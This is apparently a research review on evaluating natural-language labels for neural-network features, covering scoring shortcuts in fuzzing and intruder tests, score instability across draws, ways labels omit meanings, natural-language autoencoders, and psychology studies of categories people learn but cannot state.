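Current language models can read snippets for their meaning, so these results don't show how well an observer given only examples could do today. The programs are still a useful baseline. If a language model given 16 examples does no better than a lookup table built from the same examples, it has probably done little more than match words.

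### Comparing examples and labels with people

Making this comparison with human observers takes a lot of work. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a small study that began with 21 participants. For each of two neurons in a vision model, participants looked at five strongly activating images with the active patches marked and wrote down the concept they thought the neuron responded to. They then saw ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, and rated each of 16 patches per image as low, medium or high.

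Participants took 25 minutes on average to cover two neurons. At that rate, 600 images in each of four conditions would take about 50 hours of human work. Choosing between two images would be much faster than rating 16 patches, but the researchers would still need enough participants that no one sees the same feature in more than one condition.

The participants had both the examples and a label they had written themselves, and no group had only someone else's label. Writing the label first may also have changed how they judged the images. Someone who has just written "wheels" may rate the patches by whether they contain a wheel, even if the examples had given them a more precise impression.

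The researchers discarded responses from participants whose descriptions of both neurons were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". This is reasonable for a study of how well people explain neurons, but in a comparison of examples with labels it would exclude the most relevant participants, those who can't say what a feature responds to but may still recognise it.

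## Could a good score come from something other than a grasp of the feature?

To test an observer, researchers cut snippets out of longer texts and mark some of the tokens, and how they cut and mark them can reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, wrote rules that use only the marks, not the label or the words of the snippet. These rules did better than the language models on the same test items.

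### Rules that never read the label

Most of Chen's data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features along with their labels and test results. Chen used 1,001 fuzzing runs, in which a model reads a label and decides whether the marked tokens in a snippet activate the feature. The runs covered 500 randomly chosen features from GPT-2 small, and in nearly all of them the model judging the snippets was Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70b.

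Neuronpedia's software cuts each activating snippet to 17 tokens around the most active one. In 91 per cent of these snippets, the most active token is the ninth, in the middle. The software then marks the strongly active tokens, which almost always include the ninth. A non-activating snippet has no active tokens to mark, so the software picks some with a random number generator. It resets the generator each time, so the marks land in the same places in every non-activating snippet, and almost never in the middle.

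Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

The exact figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on non-activating snippets fell at random, the first rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the models could be due to chance. A second rule avoids this problem by using only the number of marks, which averages 3.6 on non-activating snippets and 1.9 on activating ones. It scored 0.969.

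Other software has different cues. A newer set of Neuronpedia runs, on 12 latents from Gemma 2 2B, uses longer snippets in which the peak can be anywhere. On these, the middle-token rule scored only 0.552, the models scored 0.794 and the counting rule scored 0.981. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, no longer centres snippets by default, but it marks one particular position in every non-activating snippet and in only 4.3 per cent of activating ones. A rule that answers "no" whenever that position is marked has a balanced accuracy of about 0.98.

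Chen also gives a formula for how well any rule of this kind can do. Take every possible criterion about the marks, such as "no mark at that position", and find the one that best separates the two groups. Let D be the share of activating snippets that meet it minus the share of non-activating snippets that do. Then

best balanced accuracy = (1 + D) / 2

If the marks follow the same pattern in both groups, D is zero and no such rule can beat 0.5.

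OpenAI's 2023 data lists each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first, so the order reveals which excerpts they are. On 400 neurons, Chen predicted activity on every token of those five excerpts and none elsewhere. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it can't have used it. But its published score is lower than someone could get by knowing which excerpts activate the neuron without knowing which tokens do.

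### Whether the clues changed the results

The models could have used these clues but may not have. Chen looked at the snippets in which the middle mark points to the wrong answer, 16 for each of three models. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating snippets without a middle mark and rejected all 5 non-activating snippets that had one. They seem to have judged the text and ignored the position of the marks, although 16 snippets per model is very little evidence. They may still have used the number of marks, since they tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was more accurate.

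Chen then removed the position clue by cutting 64-token windows from web text so that the peak fell at a random place. On these snippets, always predicting activity at the single best position gave a correlation of only 0.015. The observer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Over 49 features, its predictions correlated with the real activations at an average of 0.331 when it had the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. Jev must therefore have relied on the labels. Llama 3.1 8b showed the same pattern but did less well, averaging 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

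Jev's score for the same 49 features was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred snippets, and 44 of the features scored higher there than on the natural windows. Centring may not explain all of the difference, because the natural windows were also longer and contained a different mix of activating and non-activating text.

The order of the features changed less. Their ranking on centred snippets correlated at 0.73 with their ranking on natural windows, but at only 0.51 with how well the middle-token clue worked for each feature. Using a criterion fixed in advance, Chen concluded that the clue was present but had not been shown to reorder the features. The test could have missed a partial reordering, because in trials with artificial rankings it detected the clue's influence only when the clue made up at least 60 per cent of the mix.

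### What examples could teach an observer about the test

Chen didn't test observers who see examples of the feature, so we can only infer how the clues would affect them. An observer with only a label can't know that a mark in the middle means "yes". But an observer with only examples might see eight activating snippets with the middle token marked and eight non-activating snippets with marks elsewhere. It could then answer every test item correctly without learning what the feature responds to. Examples would appear to have a large advantage over the label, as if the label had left something out.

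The closest evidence comes from a small network that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict which tokens are active, given the label and the snippet. After training on 360 features, it scored 0.526 on 100 new ones. An identical network trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83 per cent of that. This second network may have learned that the middle token is usually active, or that some kinds of word activate features more often than others. The network with labels scored only 0.193 on natural windows, so it had learned much that didn't apply to them.

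That network learned from thousands of snippets, while an observer's prompt might contain only a dozen or so. Still, a capable language model may not need many to notice that the mark is always in the same place.

Removing the marks from the test snippets would solve only part of the problem. If an observer has learned from the examples that the peak is always in the middle, it can check only the ninth of each test snippet's 17 tokens. With ordinary text, it would have to consider every token.

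In the intruder task, Paulo and Belrose matched the number of marks in the intruder to the other snippets but placed those marks at random, which may still help an observer. Many latents are active on several tokens in a snippet, sometimes adjacent ones. If four snippets have a whole phrase marked and the fifth has "of", a comma and half a word marked, the observer can pick the fifth without knowing what the phrases have in common.

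To measure this effect, researchers could show an observer four snippets from four different latents, each with its real marks, and a fifth with random marks. The first four would have nothing in common, so an observer who chose the fifth more than 20 per cent of the time would be going by the marks. If that happened, researchers could replace the intruder's random marks with marks on the tokens that activate its own latent.

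### Repeated tokens and repeated texts

An observer may also look only at the active token. In the protein test by Jedryszek and Crook, a rule of picking the snippet that lacked the most common marked amino acid was right 33 per cent of the time, almost as often as Claude.

Of the 17 latents on which Claude did well, seven are at least weakly active on many occurrences of their preferred amino acid. The other ten are active on at most 18 per cent of occurrences, so their activity depends mostly on context. The intruder scores didn't separate the two groups.

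In a separate step, Claude wrote a description of each latent, and the researchers checked it against protein databases. Claude named the right amino acid for all 17, but the context it described matched the databases in only 11 of the 16 cases they could check.

Text has the same problem. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an observer could find the intruder just by looking for the snippet without "stop". The test can show whether the observer has noticed the negation only if the intruder also contains "stop", as in "the bus stop".

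Sometimes the test repeats passages from the examples, because large collections of web text contain many copies of the same licences, adverts and news reports. An observer can match these copies without knowing what activates the feature.

Delphi draws the explainer's snippets and the test snippets from the same random seed, and Chen found that 10 of each feature's 50 test snippets were exact copies of ones the explainer had been shown. This helps a label-only observer little, but an example-only observer given the explainer's snippets would have the answers to those 10 in its prompt.

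Suppose an observer is right on 70 per cent of new snippets and on every snippet it has already seen. If a fifth of the test consists of repeats, its accuracy will be 76 per cent. The repeats add six points, which is twice the average lead that example images had over a sentence in Gu and colleagues' study.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

If a shared token often suffices for a good score, even an untrained network might have features that score well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the learned parameters with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' internal states. Llama 3.1 70b then wrote labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder and used them in fuzzing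 tests.

For the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, scores from the random networks overlapped with those from the trained one. They also ran the trained network with the vector for each token replaced by fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. This makes sense because a random network still starts from the same vector whenever it reads the word "stop", so a latent can track that word, whereas fresh noise leaves a latent nothing in the text to track.

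To see how narrow the latents were, the researchers measured how a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If p is a token's share of the total activation in the latent's strongest examples, the entropy is

−Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 if a single token accounts for all of a latent's activation and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. It was generally lower in the random networks, whose latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones.

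Trained and random networks don't always get similar scores. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, and Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference for single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find more in a trained network than in a random one.

They tested only labels, but example-only scores would probably be high as well. An intruder task is easy when four snippets have "stop" marked, whether or not the network has learned anything. A high score would correctly show that the observer can predict the latent, and would be misleading only as evidence that training had produced a concept.

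The example advantage is less open to this mistake. A one-word label describes a one-word latent completely, so predictions from the examples and from the label should be about equally accurate. But if such latents make up most of a sample, they will bring the average advantage closer to zero and could hide a large advantage among the more complex ones. Reporting results separately for latents with low and high entropy would prevent this.

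### Guessing without examples or a label

Observers may also know enough to guess the answers without help. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's output, such as which profession it would assign to the subject of a short biography. In one condition, the models saw only a description of the task, the names of the classes and the text, with no examples of the classifier's outputs and no explanation of how it worked.

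The researchers chose the test items so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. A model that always answered correctly would match the classifier 50 per cent of the time. On several datasets the models matched it more than 70 per cent of the time, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding examples or explanations changed few predictions.

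Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mostly solved the classification task on their own, though they don't claim that the models made no use of the explanations. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Larger models that reason might use the explanations more.

Hiding the class names behind terms like "Class_1" caused a new problem, because the most helpful explanation was then one that revealed the hidden class's name. It beat every real explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier reached its decisions.

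The models in this study knew what the classifier was for, and they knew from the class names which answers were possible. Predicting a feature is different because someone asked whether an unknown latent is active on a sentence about rope has neither piece of information, and should do little better than chance. How much better depends on the test items, as Zimmermann and colleagues found when people scored about 60 per cent on partly covered photographs without any reference images.

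### The luck of the draw

Even without shortcuts, a feature's score can depend heavily on which snippets the researchers happen to draw. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the labels of about 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They then rescored the same latents, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

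They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features is how much a feature's score moves from one run to the next. If true scores differ between features by a standard deviation of 10 points, and a new draw typically moves each score by another 10, the ICC is 0.5. Values near or below zero mean that a feature's score in one run is no guide to its score in the next. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia first, then Apertus:

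| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Redrawing the examples disrupted simulation and detection scores more than changing the explainer did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. For both methods, the ten top-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random selections would.

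The averages hid most of this. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different sources of text. A low ICC doesn't always mean that individual scores move a lot, because it can also occur when the features in a sample are all about equally easy. A change of source can also be meaningful, since a latent for programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia.

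van der Ben and colleagues didn't test example-only observers, which may be even more sensitive to the draw. An explainer can find the common thread in 40 snippets and pass it on in a sentence, while an observer who sees four of them depends on what those four happen to contain. If a study uses only one draw, a large example advantage for a particular feature may just mean that the draw was lucky.

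### Controls

Each of these problems calls for its own control:

| What might raise the score | Control |
|---|---|
| The peak is always in the same position | Cut snippets at random offsets |
| Marks differ in number or position | Give non-activating snippets the mark patterns of activating ones |
| The observer learns from the examples how the test was built | Show examples of another feature, prepared in the same way |
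| The active token is always the same | Test tokens that weren't in the examples |
| Non-activating snippets are too different | Add hard negatives, which resemble the activating snippets |
| Examples and test share text | Take them from different documents and remove near-duplicates |
| The observer can guess from the test item | Include a condition with no information about the feature |
| The draw was lucky | Repeat the test with several draws |

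Chen's first attempt at these controls failed. Joining four centred snippets into a longer passage only moved the peaks to the middle of each snippet, and a rule based on those positions did as well as Jev. Cutting new windows at random offsets worked. Chen also worked out how to match the marks but didn't build a test that did so.

A ban on shared tokens can also be too strict. If a latent is active only on "stop", the ban leaves no active token to test, so even an observer who understood the latent perfectly couldn't show it. For these latents, the useful test items contain "stop" in contexts where the latent is off. When a latent responds to several words, researchers can report accuracy separately for words the observer has seen and words it hasn't.

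*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines two of the controls in a test of labels. The explainer's snippets and the test snippets come from separate sets of articles, each containing about 500,000 tokens. The test includes up to 50 random non-activating snippets and up to 50 in which the latent is off but another latent with a similar direction is active. An observer with only a rough idea of the topic will tend to get the second kind wrong.

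With no information, an observer can use only what is odd about the test items. With examples from another feature, it can also learn how the researchers prepared the snippets, so any improvement over the no-information condition must come from that and not from the feature being tested.

But the second control may underestimate the problem. An observer shown examples about cooking and then tested on snippets about law may answer "off" every time because the subject is different, even though the marks are in the usual place. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent, although the same marks might have helped it on snippets about cooking. Researchers can check for this with items like the 16 that Chen found for each model, in which the marks point to one answer and the text to the other.

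## What does a written label leave out?

If examples still predict a feature better than its label does after all these controls, the label has probably lost something, but the size of the gap doesn't show what. The label may be too broad, name the wrong property, or leave out a second meaning, an exception or how strongly the feature responds, and these problems need different repairs.

### Too broad, or the wrong property

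One latent in Gemma 2 9B responds to text about the programming language Dart. Its default label on Neuronpedia was about coding syntax and web development. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this label by having a language model write a text that fit it. The model wrote a tip about buttons in an HTML page, and the latent's activation on it was 0. A label that named Dart and some of its code libraries led to a text with an activation of 135.5, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6.

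The first label is true, since Dart code is code, and someone checking it against the latent's examples might well accept it. But an observer who relied on it would predict activity in almost any program. Labels this broad also blur the differences between features, because an observer has to make the same predictions for any two features with the same label. He and colleagues measured how often unrelated latents in Llama 3.1 8B get similar labels. The rate was 15.9 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels and 3.7 per cent for their own.

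Another latent in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 had labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The label correctly described "Hates", but the verb form wasn't what activated the latent. A sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report produced an activation of 0. A text with three invented film titles, written from a label that mentioned "Hates" and films, reached 12.4.

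He and colleagues trained a model to write the more specific labels. The model receives a latent's direction instead of example snippets. It first learns from Neuronpedia's labels, then writes several candidate labels for each new latent. Another model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation any of those texts produces. Further training teaches the labeling model to prefer high-scoring candidates to plausible ones that score lower. For one latent, the label changed from HTML tags in general to superscript tags, and the share of texts written from the label that activated the latent rose from 0% to 100%.

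This score uses only the highest activation, so it doesn't penalize a label that covers just one of the contexts in which a latent is active.

### Second meanings, exceptions and strength

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN, an early program for labelling neurons in vision networks. One neuron in the 2022 paper responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes.

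MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked. One model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe these regions, E, with the phrase d. Another estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the phrase for any neuron at all. MILAN picks the phrase with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term favours phrases that fit the images. The second favours unusual phrases, so that a vague description doesn't score highly just because it fits nearly everything. When λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the phrase becomes once the images are known. But this also penalizes ordinary words such as "the" and tends to produce awkward English. The researchers therefore set λ to 0.2 and considered only 50 phrases that the first model rated as likely.

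This makes it harder for a complete description to win. A phrase's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so every extra word lowers p(d | E). An example with invented probabilities shows the effect:

| Phrase | Probability given the images | Probability for any neuron | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog faces | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.3 | −1.4 |
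| dog faces and cupcakes | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 6.9 | −2.3 |

When λ is 1, the complete phrase scores much higher than the shorter one because it is so unusual. Lowering λ to 0.2 cuts the weight on rarity to a fifth, so the shorter phrase scores higher.

This may not be why MILAN missed the cupcakes, since the model might not have recognised them. The training data could also have contributed. The researchers asked people what a set of image regions had in common and trained MILAN on their descriptions. That question encourages people to look for one theme even when there are two.

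Another neuron in the paper activates on grass only when animals are nearby. An observer using the label "grass" would wrongly predict that it also activates on empty lawns. An explainer shown only activating images may miss that the animals matter.

MILAN also discards the strength of a neuron's response before it writes a label. It marks the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile, but not how far above. Labels for language model features usually leave out strength too. The highest activation Neuronpedia recorded for the "Hates" latent was 3.0, about a quarter of its activation on the text with three titles. An observer who had only a label about film titles would have no reason to expect that difference.

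### Is the label bad, or the feature?

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures to find out why a label and a feature don't match.

For clarity, a language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on ordinary text. If P is the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more than an ordinary text does, clarity is

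|2P − 1|

so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Responsiveness uses the same formula, but with real texts that a model has sorted by whether they contain the concept in the label. Purity is high if the texts that activate the feature most strongly nearly all contain the concept. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the network write about the concept more often.

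One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Clarity was low because texts written from the label didn't activate the feature strongly. Responsiveness and purity were high because the real texts that activated it strongly mentioned a belt of some kind. This combination suggests the label is close but not precise enough. By contrast, a feature that responded to "each" and to many unrelated words had low clarity and low purity.

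A feature can have low purity because its label is incomplete. Puri and colleagues accept a feature with several unrelated meanings as long as its label describes all of them. A researcher could add the missing meanings to the label and measure purity again. If purity rises, the original label was incomplete.

Puri and colleagues also tried different explainers on latents from Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google published for Gemma 2:

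| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Much of the loss in the weakest explainer's labels therefore came from the explainer rather than the latents. Using 50 examples instead of 5 helped less, raising clarity from 0.56 to 0.60. Even GPT-4o's labels scored well below perfect, and the test can't show how much of the remaining loss a better explainer could recover.

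Autoencoder latents had higher purity than the model's own neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). This fits the idea that autoencoders separate unrelated meanings but produce features that need more exact descriptions. Clarity fell to 0.46 in an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents instead of 16,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders divide concepts into finer ones that are harder for an explainer to describe.

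Among the labels that Choi and colleagues wrote for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the tenth with the best simulation scores had lower purity than a random sample, and only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness. A researcher who selects labels by simulation score alone could therefore end up with labels that omit a neuron's other meanings.

### Explainers that beat their training labels

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that explainers cause part of the loss. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write labels for its own latents, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. On 1,550 latents held out from training, a simulator's predictions had an average correlation of 0.456 with the real activations when it used the trained model's labels, compared with 0.433 when it used Neuronpedia's.

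The improvement is small but statistically significant. Better sentences existed for the same latents, so the explainers that wrote Neuronpedia's labels must be responsible for some of what those labels lost. One possible reason for the improvement is that mistakes in individual labels partly cancelled out over thousands of training examples.

Like He and colleagues' model, this explainer received the latent's direction but no snippets, so its labels may contain information that the usual examples don't. Even so, with a correlation of 0.456, the labels are far from complete descriptions.

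### Running part of a network on labels

The tests so far score labels one at a time. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested thousands of them together by replacing real activations inside a network with ones predicted from the labels. If the labels contained everything that mattered, the network should have worked about as well as before.

The researchers replaced part of one layer of Pythia 160M with a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but predicts that part's output from its input. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, 32 of which are active at each token. Llama 3 8B then read each latent's label along with a passage and predicted the latent's activation on the last token. The researchers put these predictions into the network and measured how well it could still predict the next token.

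When predictions from the labels replaced the activations of all the latents, the network did about as well as an earlier version trained on only 10 to 15 per cent of the text. Some of this damage came from the transcoder, which even with real activations reduced the network to the level of a version trained on 25 per cent. The predictions did enough further damage that the result was similar to setting the output of that part of the layer to zero. Predicting that every latent was off, without using the labels, would have worked almost as well.

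The main problem was false positives. Llama correctly identified about 80 per cent of the inactive latents, but 32,736 latents are inactive at each token, so the other 20 per cent come to about 6,500 false positives, compared with 32 latents that are active.

Paulo and Belrose reduced the problem by adjusting each latent's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations, which are nearly always zero. This removed many false positives but also many correct predictions. The results above include this adjustment. Without it, the network did about as badly as one that had barely been trained. With a more exact version, the network did better than when the researchers set the output to zero.

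Some of the damage may have come from Llama 3 8B being bad at predicting activations, rather than from what the labels left out. A similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, did badly at the intruder task even with examples. The experiment did not have Llama 3 8B predict activations from examples. If those predictions had caused as much damage as the ones from labels, the model would have been a more likely cause than the labels.

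Paulo and Belrose conclude that labels need to include where a feature is off and how active it is when it is on. They suggest showing explainers pairs of very similar features, so that the explainers have to write labels that distinguish the two.

### Passing a whole state through text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic measured a related loss in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural-language autoencoder has two parts, both copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns the model's internal state at one token into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the state from that text alone. The researchers train the two parts together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original state.

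They report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the states)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average state. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variance didn't survive the passage through text.

These figures are for whole internal states, not single features. Each state combines many features, so a text could omit one that accounts for 0.1 per cent of the variance and the score would fall by only about 0.001. Each text also describes the network's state at just one point in one passage, whereas a label has to describe a feature across all passages.

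Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in its meaning. Cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the score much more. But the longer texts also contained many false claims about the model's input passage, such as the name of a king the passage hadn't mentioned.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score doesn't show whether a description is true. In their example, a text says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the state from the first claim alone. If so, replacing the second with a false claim about the reader's social class might not change the score.

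Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which may count against this objection. They also found that deleting false claims related to the passage hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that wording close to the right topic helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. Both differences were noisy, and the test covered only claims about the passage, not claims about what the model was doing.

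A result from a similar system, developed independently by Chalnev, also supports the critique. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's texts identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. However, simple linear classifiers working directly on the states were better at sorting them into categories. A text can therefore be distinctive enough to identify a state without being especially useful as a description of it.

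A score of 0.6 to 0.8 may overstate how much a person could learn from the text, because a false detail can help the reconstructor but mislead the person. The score also depends on the skill of both models, so a low score wouldn't prove that the missing information can't be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some of it can't, but they call the concern speculative.

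The researchers had already warned that their training doesn't force the texts to be true, and they checked their main findings by other methods. In one case, the text suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the text, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's internal state. About half the time, Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words have an effect, but say that the evidence for the plan came from changing the model's state and observing what it wrote, not from the reconstruction score.

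There seems to be no direct reply to the critique, but Bazzani and Mossing (2026) address the false claims in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing also worked on the original study. In a short final stage of training, they rewarded claims that a judge could verify and penalized those it found false. The texts became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges.

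Bazzani and Mossing also found that the text can become less useful even as reconstruction keeps improving. After early gains, the texts became less likely to include a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to indicate when a book was written. The researchers suggest that training may have replaced this information with details more useful for recovering the state.

### Which losses could a better label repair?

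Adding detail could fix many labels that are too broad, if the explainer knows which details matter. The Dart and superscript labels improved when they became more specific. Showing the explainer low-activation examples can also improve a label without making it longer, as it did in Gu and colleagues' bird study.

Making a label longer won't fix it if it names the wrong property. Several paragraphs about verbs ending in "-s" would still miss the film titles. It would help more to write several competing labels, generate texts from each and see which texts activate the feature. For the "Hates" latent, one sentence with ordinary verbs was enough to show that the label was wrong.

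If a label misses a second meaning, the researcher needs to keep several labels instead of choosing the best one. "Dog faces" and "cupcakes" are both good descriptions of part of what the neuron does, and an observer could predict activity when either applies. This becomes less practical as the number of meanings grows, and every added label brings its own false positives. To check whether a label is worth keeping, the researcher can remove it and measure whether the predictions get worse.

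Some exceptions are easy to state, such as "grass, but only near animals", but others are more like a list of special cases. For the latent that responds to words starting with S but may be off on "short" and "small", the label would have to name every exception. A few non-activating examples next to the label would at least show the observer that the rule has exceptions, though not what all of them are.

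Examples would probably add the most information about activation strength. A label can indicate that a feature responds more strongly to one thing than another, but three snippets with activations of 2, 5 and 9 also show roughly how much more. When Puri and colleagues gave explainers the activation values instead of only marking the active words, the clarity of the labels rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59. Those explainers still had to turn the numbers into a sentence, whereas an observer given the snippets along with the label could use the numbers directly.

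## What kinds of feature can be recognised but not named?

Rewriting a label helps only if somebody can find the right words. For some features perhaps nobody can, even though an observer who has seen a few examples predicts new cases well. To look for such features, a researcher would give the same new snippets to a label-only observer and an example-only observer, then sort the features by which of the two succeeds:

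| | Label predicts well | Label predicts poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples predict well** | The feature has a pattern, and words convey it | Observers recognise a pattern that the label doesn't convey |
| **Examples predict poorly** | The label conveys something that the observer couldn't get from the examples | The feature has no pattern, or none that these observers can find |

A feature that tracks one word should be easy to predict from either a label or examples. A label may succeed where examples fail if the feature is active in more contexts than a few snippets can cover, or if the explainer had information that the snippets don't show.

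A feature's row in the table depends on the observer. Most of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's intruder task would belong in the bottom row with Llama 3.1 8B as the observer, but many of them would move to the top row with people as observers.

Sorting also requires a cut-off between "well" and "poorly". Some features will land on the wrong side of it by chance, so the researcher should check the sorting on a second set of test items.

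### Four explanations for a failed label

When examples predict well and the label doesn't, the explainer may simply have written a poor label. The feature may have several meanings, or the observer may be using a surface cue. Or there may be no words for the pattern. Each explanation predicts a different result when the researcher changes the test:

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
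|---|---|---|
| Poor label | Ask several explainers, including people, for new labels from the same examples | One new label predicts as well as the examples |
| Several meanings | Group the activating snippets by theme, label each group and predict "on" if any label fits | The list of labels predicts as well as the examples, but no label for a single theme does |
| Surface cue | Remove the cue from the test snippets, or add it to non-activating ones | The example-only observer's accuracy falls |
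| No available words | Make all these changes, then allow labels of a page or more | The examples still predict better |

The test for a surface cue lowers the example-only score, while the tests for a poor label and for several meanings raise the label's score. A feature can have more than one of these problems, so the researcher should remove any surface cue before improving the label.

A missing word isn't much of an obstacle by itself. English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, but the phrase is clear. Features that no phrase describes well enough are more interesting. Repeated failure to write a good description is only weak evidence that none exists, because the next attempt might succeed.

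Better evidence would come from people who see the same examples separately, sort new snippets, and then write down how they did it. If they sort them correctly but newcomers who read their descriptions can't, they have learned something they didn't manage to write down.

### Categories that people learn but can't state

Psychologists have produced this situation in the laboratory. Gregory Ashby and Todd Maddox often use simple figures, such as lines that vary in length and angle. A participant assigns each line to category A or B, finds out whether the answer was right, and continues for hundreds of trials.

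In a rule-based task, one property decides the answer. For example, every line longer than a certain length belongs to A. In an information-integration task, both properties count. If x is the length and y the angle, each on a suitable scale, a line belongs to A when

x > y

The rule for sorting the lines is hard to put into everyday words because it compares a length with an angle, but people can learn to sort them well above chance. When asked how they do it, they often can't explain, or they give a simple rule that doesn't match their choices.

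Ashby and Maddox attribute the two kinds of learning to separate brain systems. In their account, one system tests rules that a person could state and relies on working memory, while the other gradually links what a person sees to a response and needs prompt feedback. In 2003, Maddox, Ashby and Corey Bohil reported that delaying feedback by a few seconds impaired information-integration learning but had little effect on rule-based learning.

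Other psychologists think one system is enough. Nosofsky and John Kruschke showed in 2002 that a model based on similarity to remembered examples could reproduce one of the results that seemed to require two systems. Ben Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish argued in 2011 that the evidence for separate systems was weak. One recurring problem is that the rule-based task often depends on one property and the information-integration task on two, so the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in how easily people can state the answer.

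The number of systems matters less for naming features, because someone who judges by resemblance to remembered examples has no rule to report, however many systems there are. The experimenters can state the category exactly, since they wrote the inequality that defines it, so a learner's inability to describe a category doesn't show that it has no description.

The latents of a standard sparse autoencoder have a similar form. If h is the network's internal state, the activation is

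a = max(0, w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights and b sets the threshold. This is a complete description of how the latent depends on the state, but it doesn't tell a reader which sentences activate it. A description has to be both accurate and usable to serve as a label.

People needed hundreds of trials with feedback to learn the laboratory categories. An observer with 16 snippets might fail to predict what activates a feature of this kind, making the feature seem to have no pattern.

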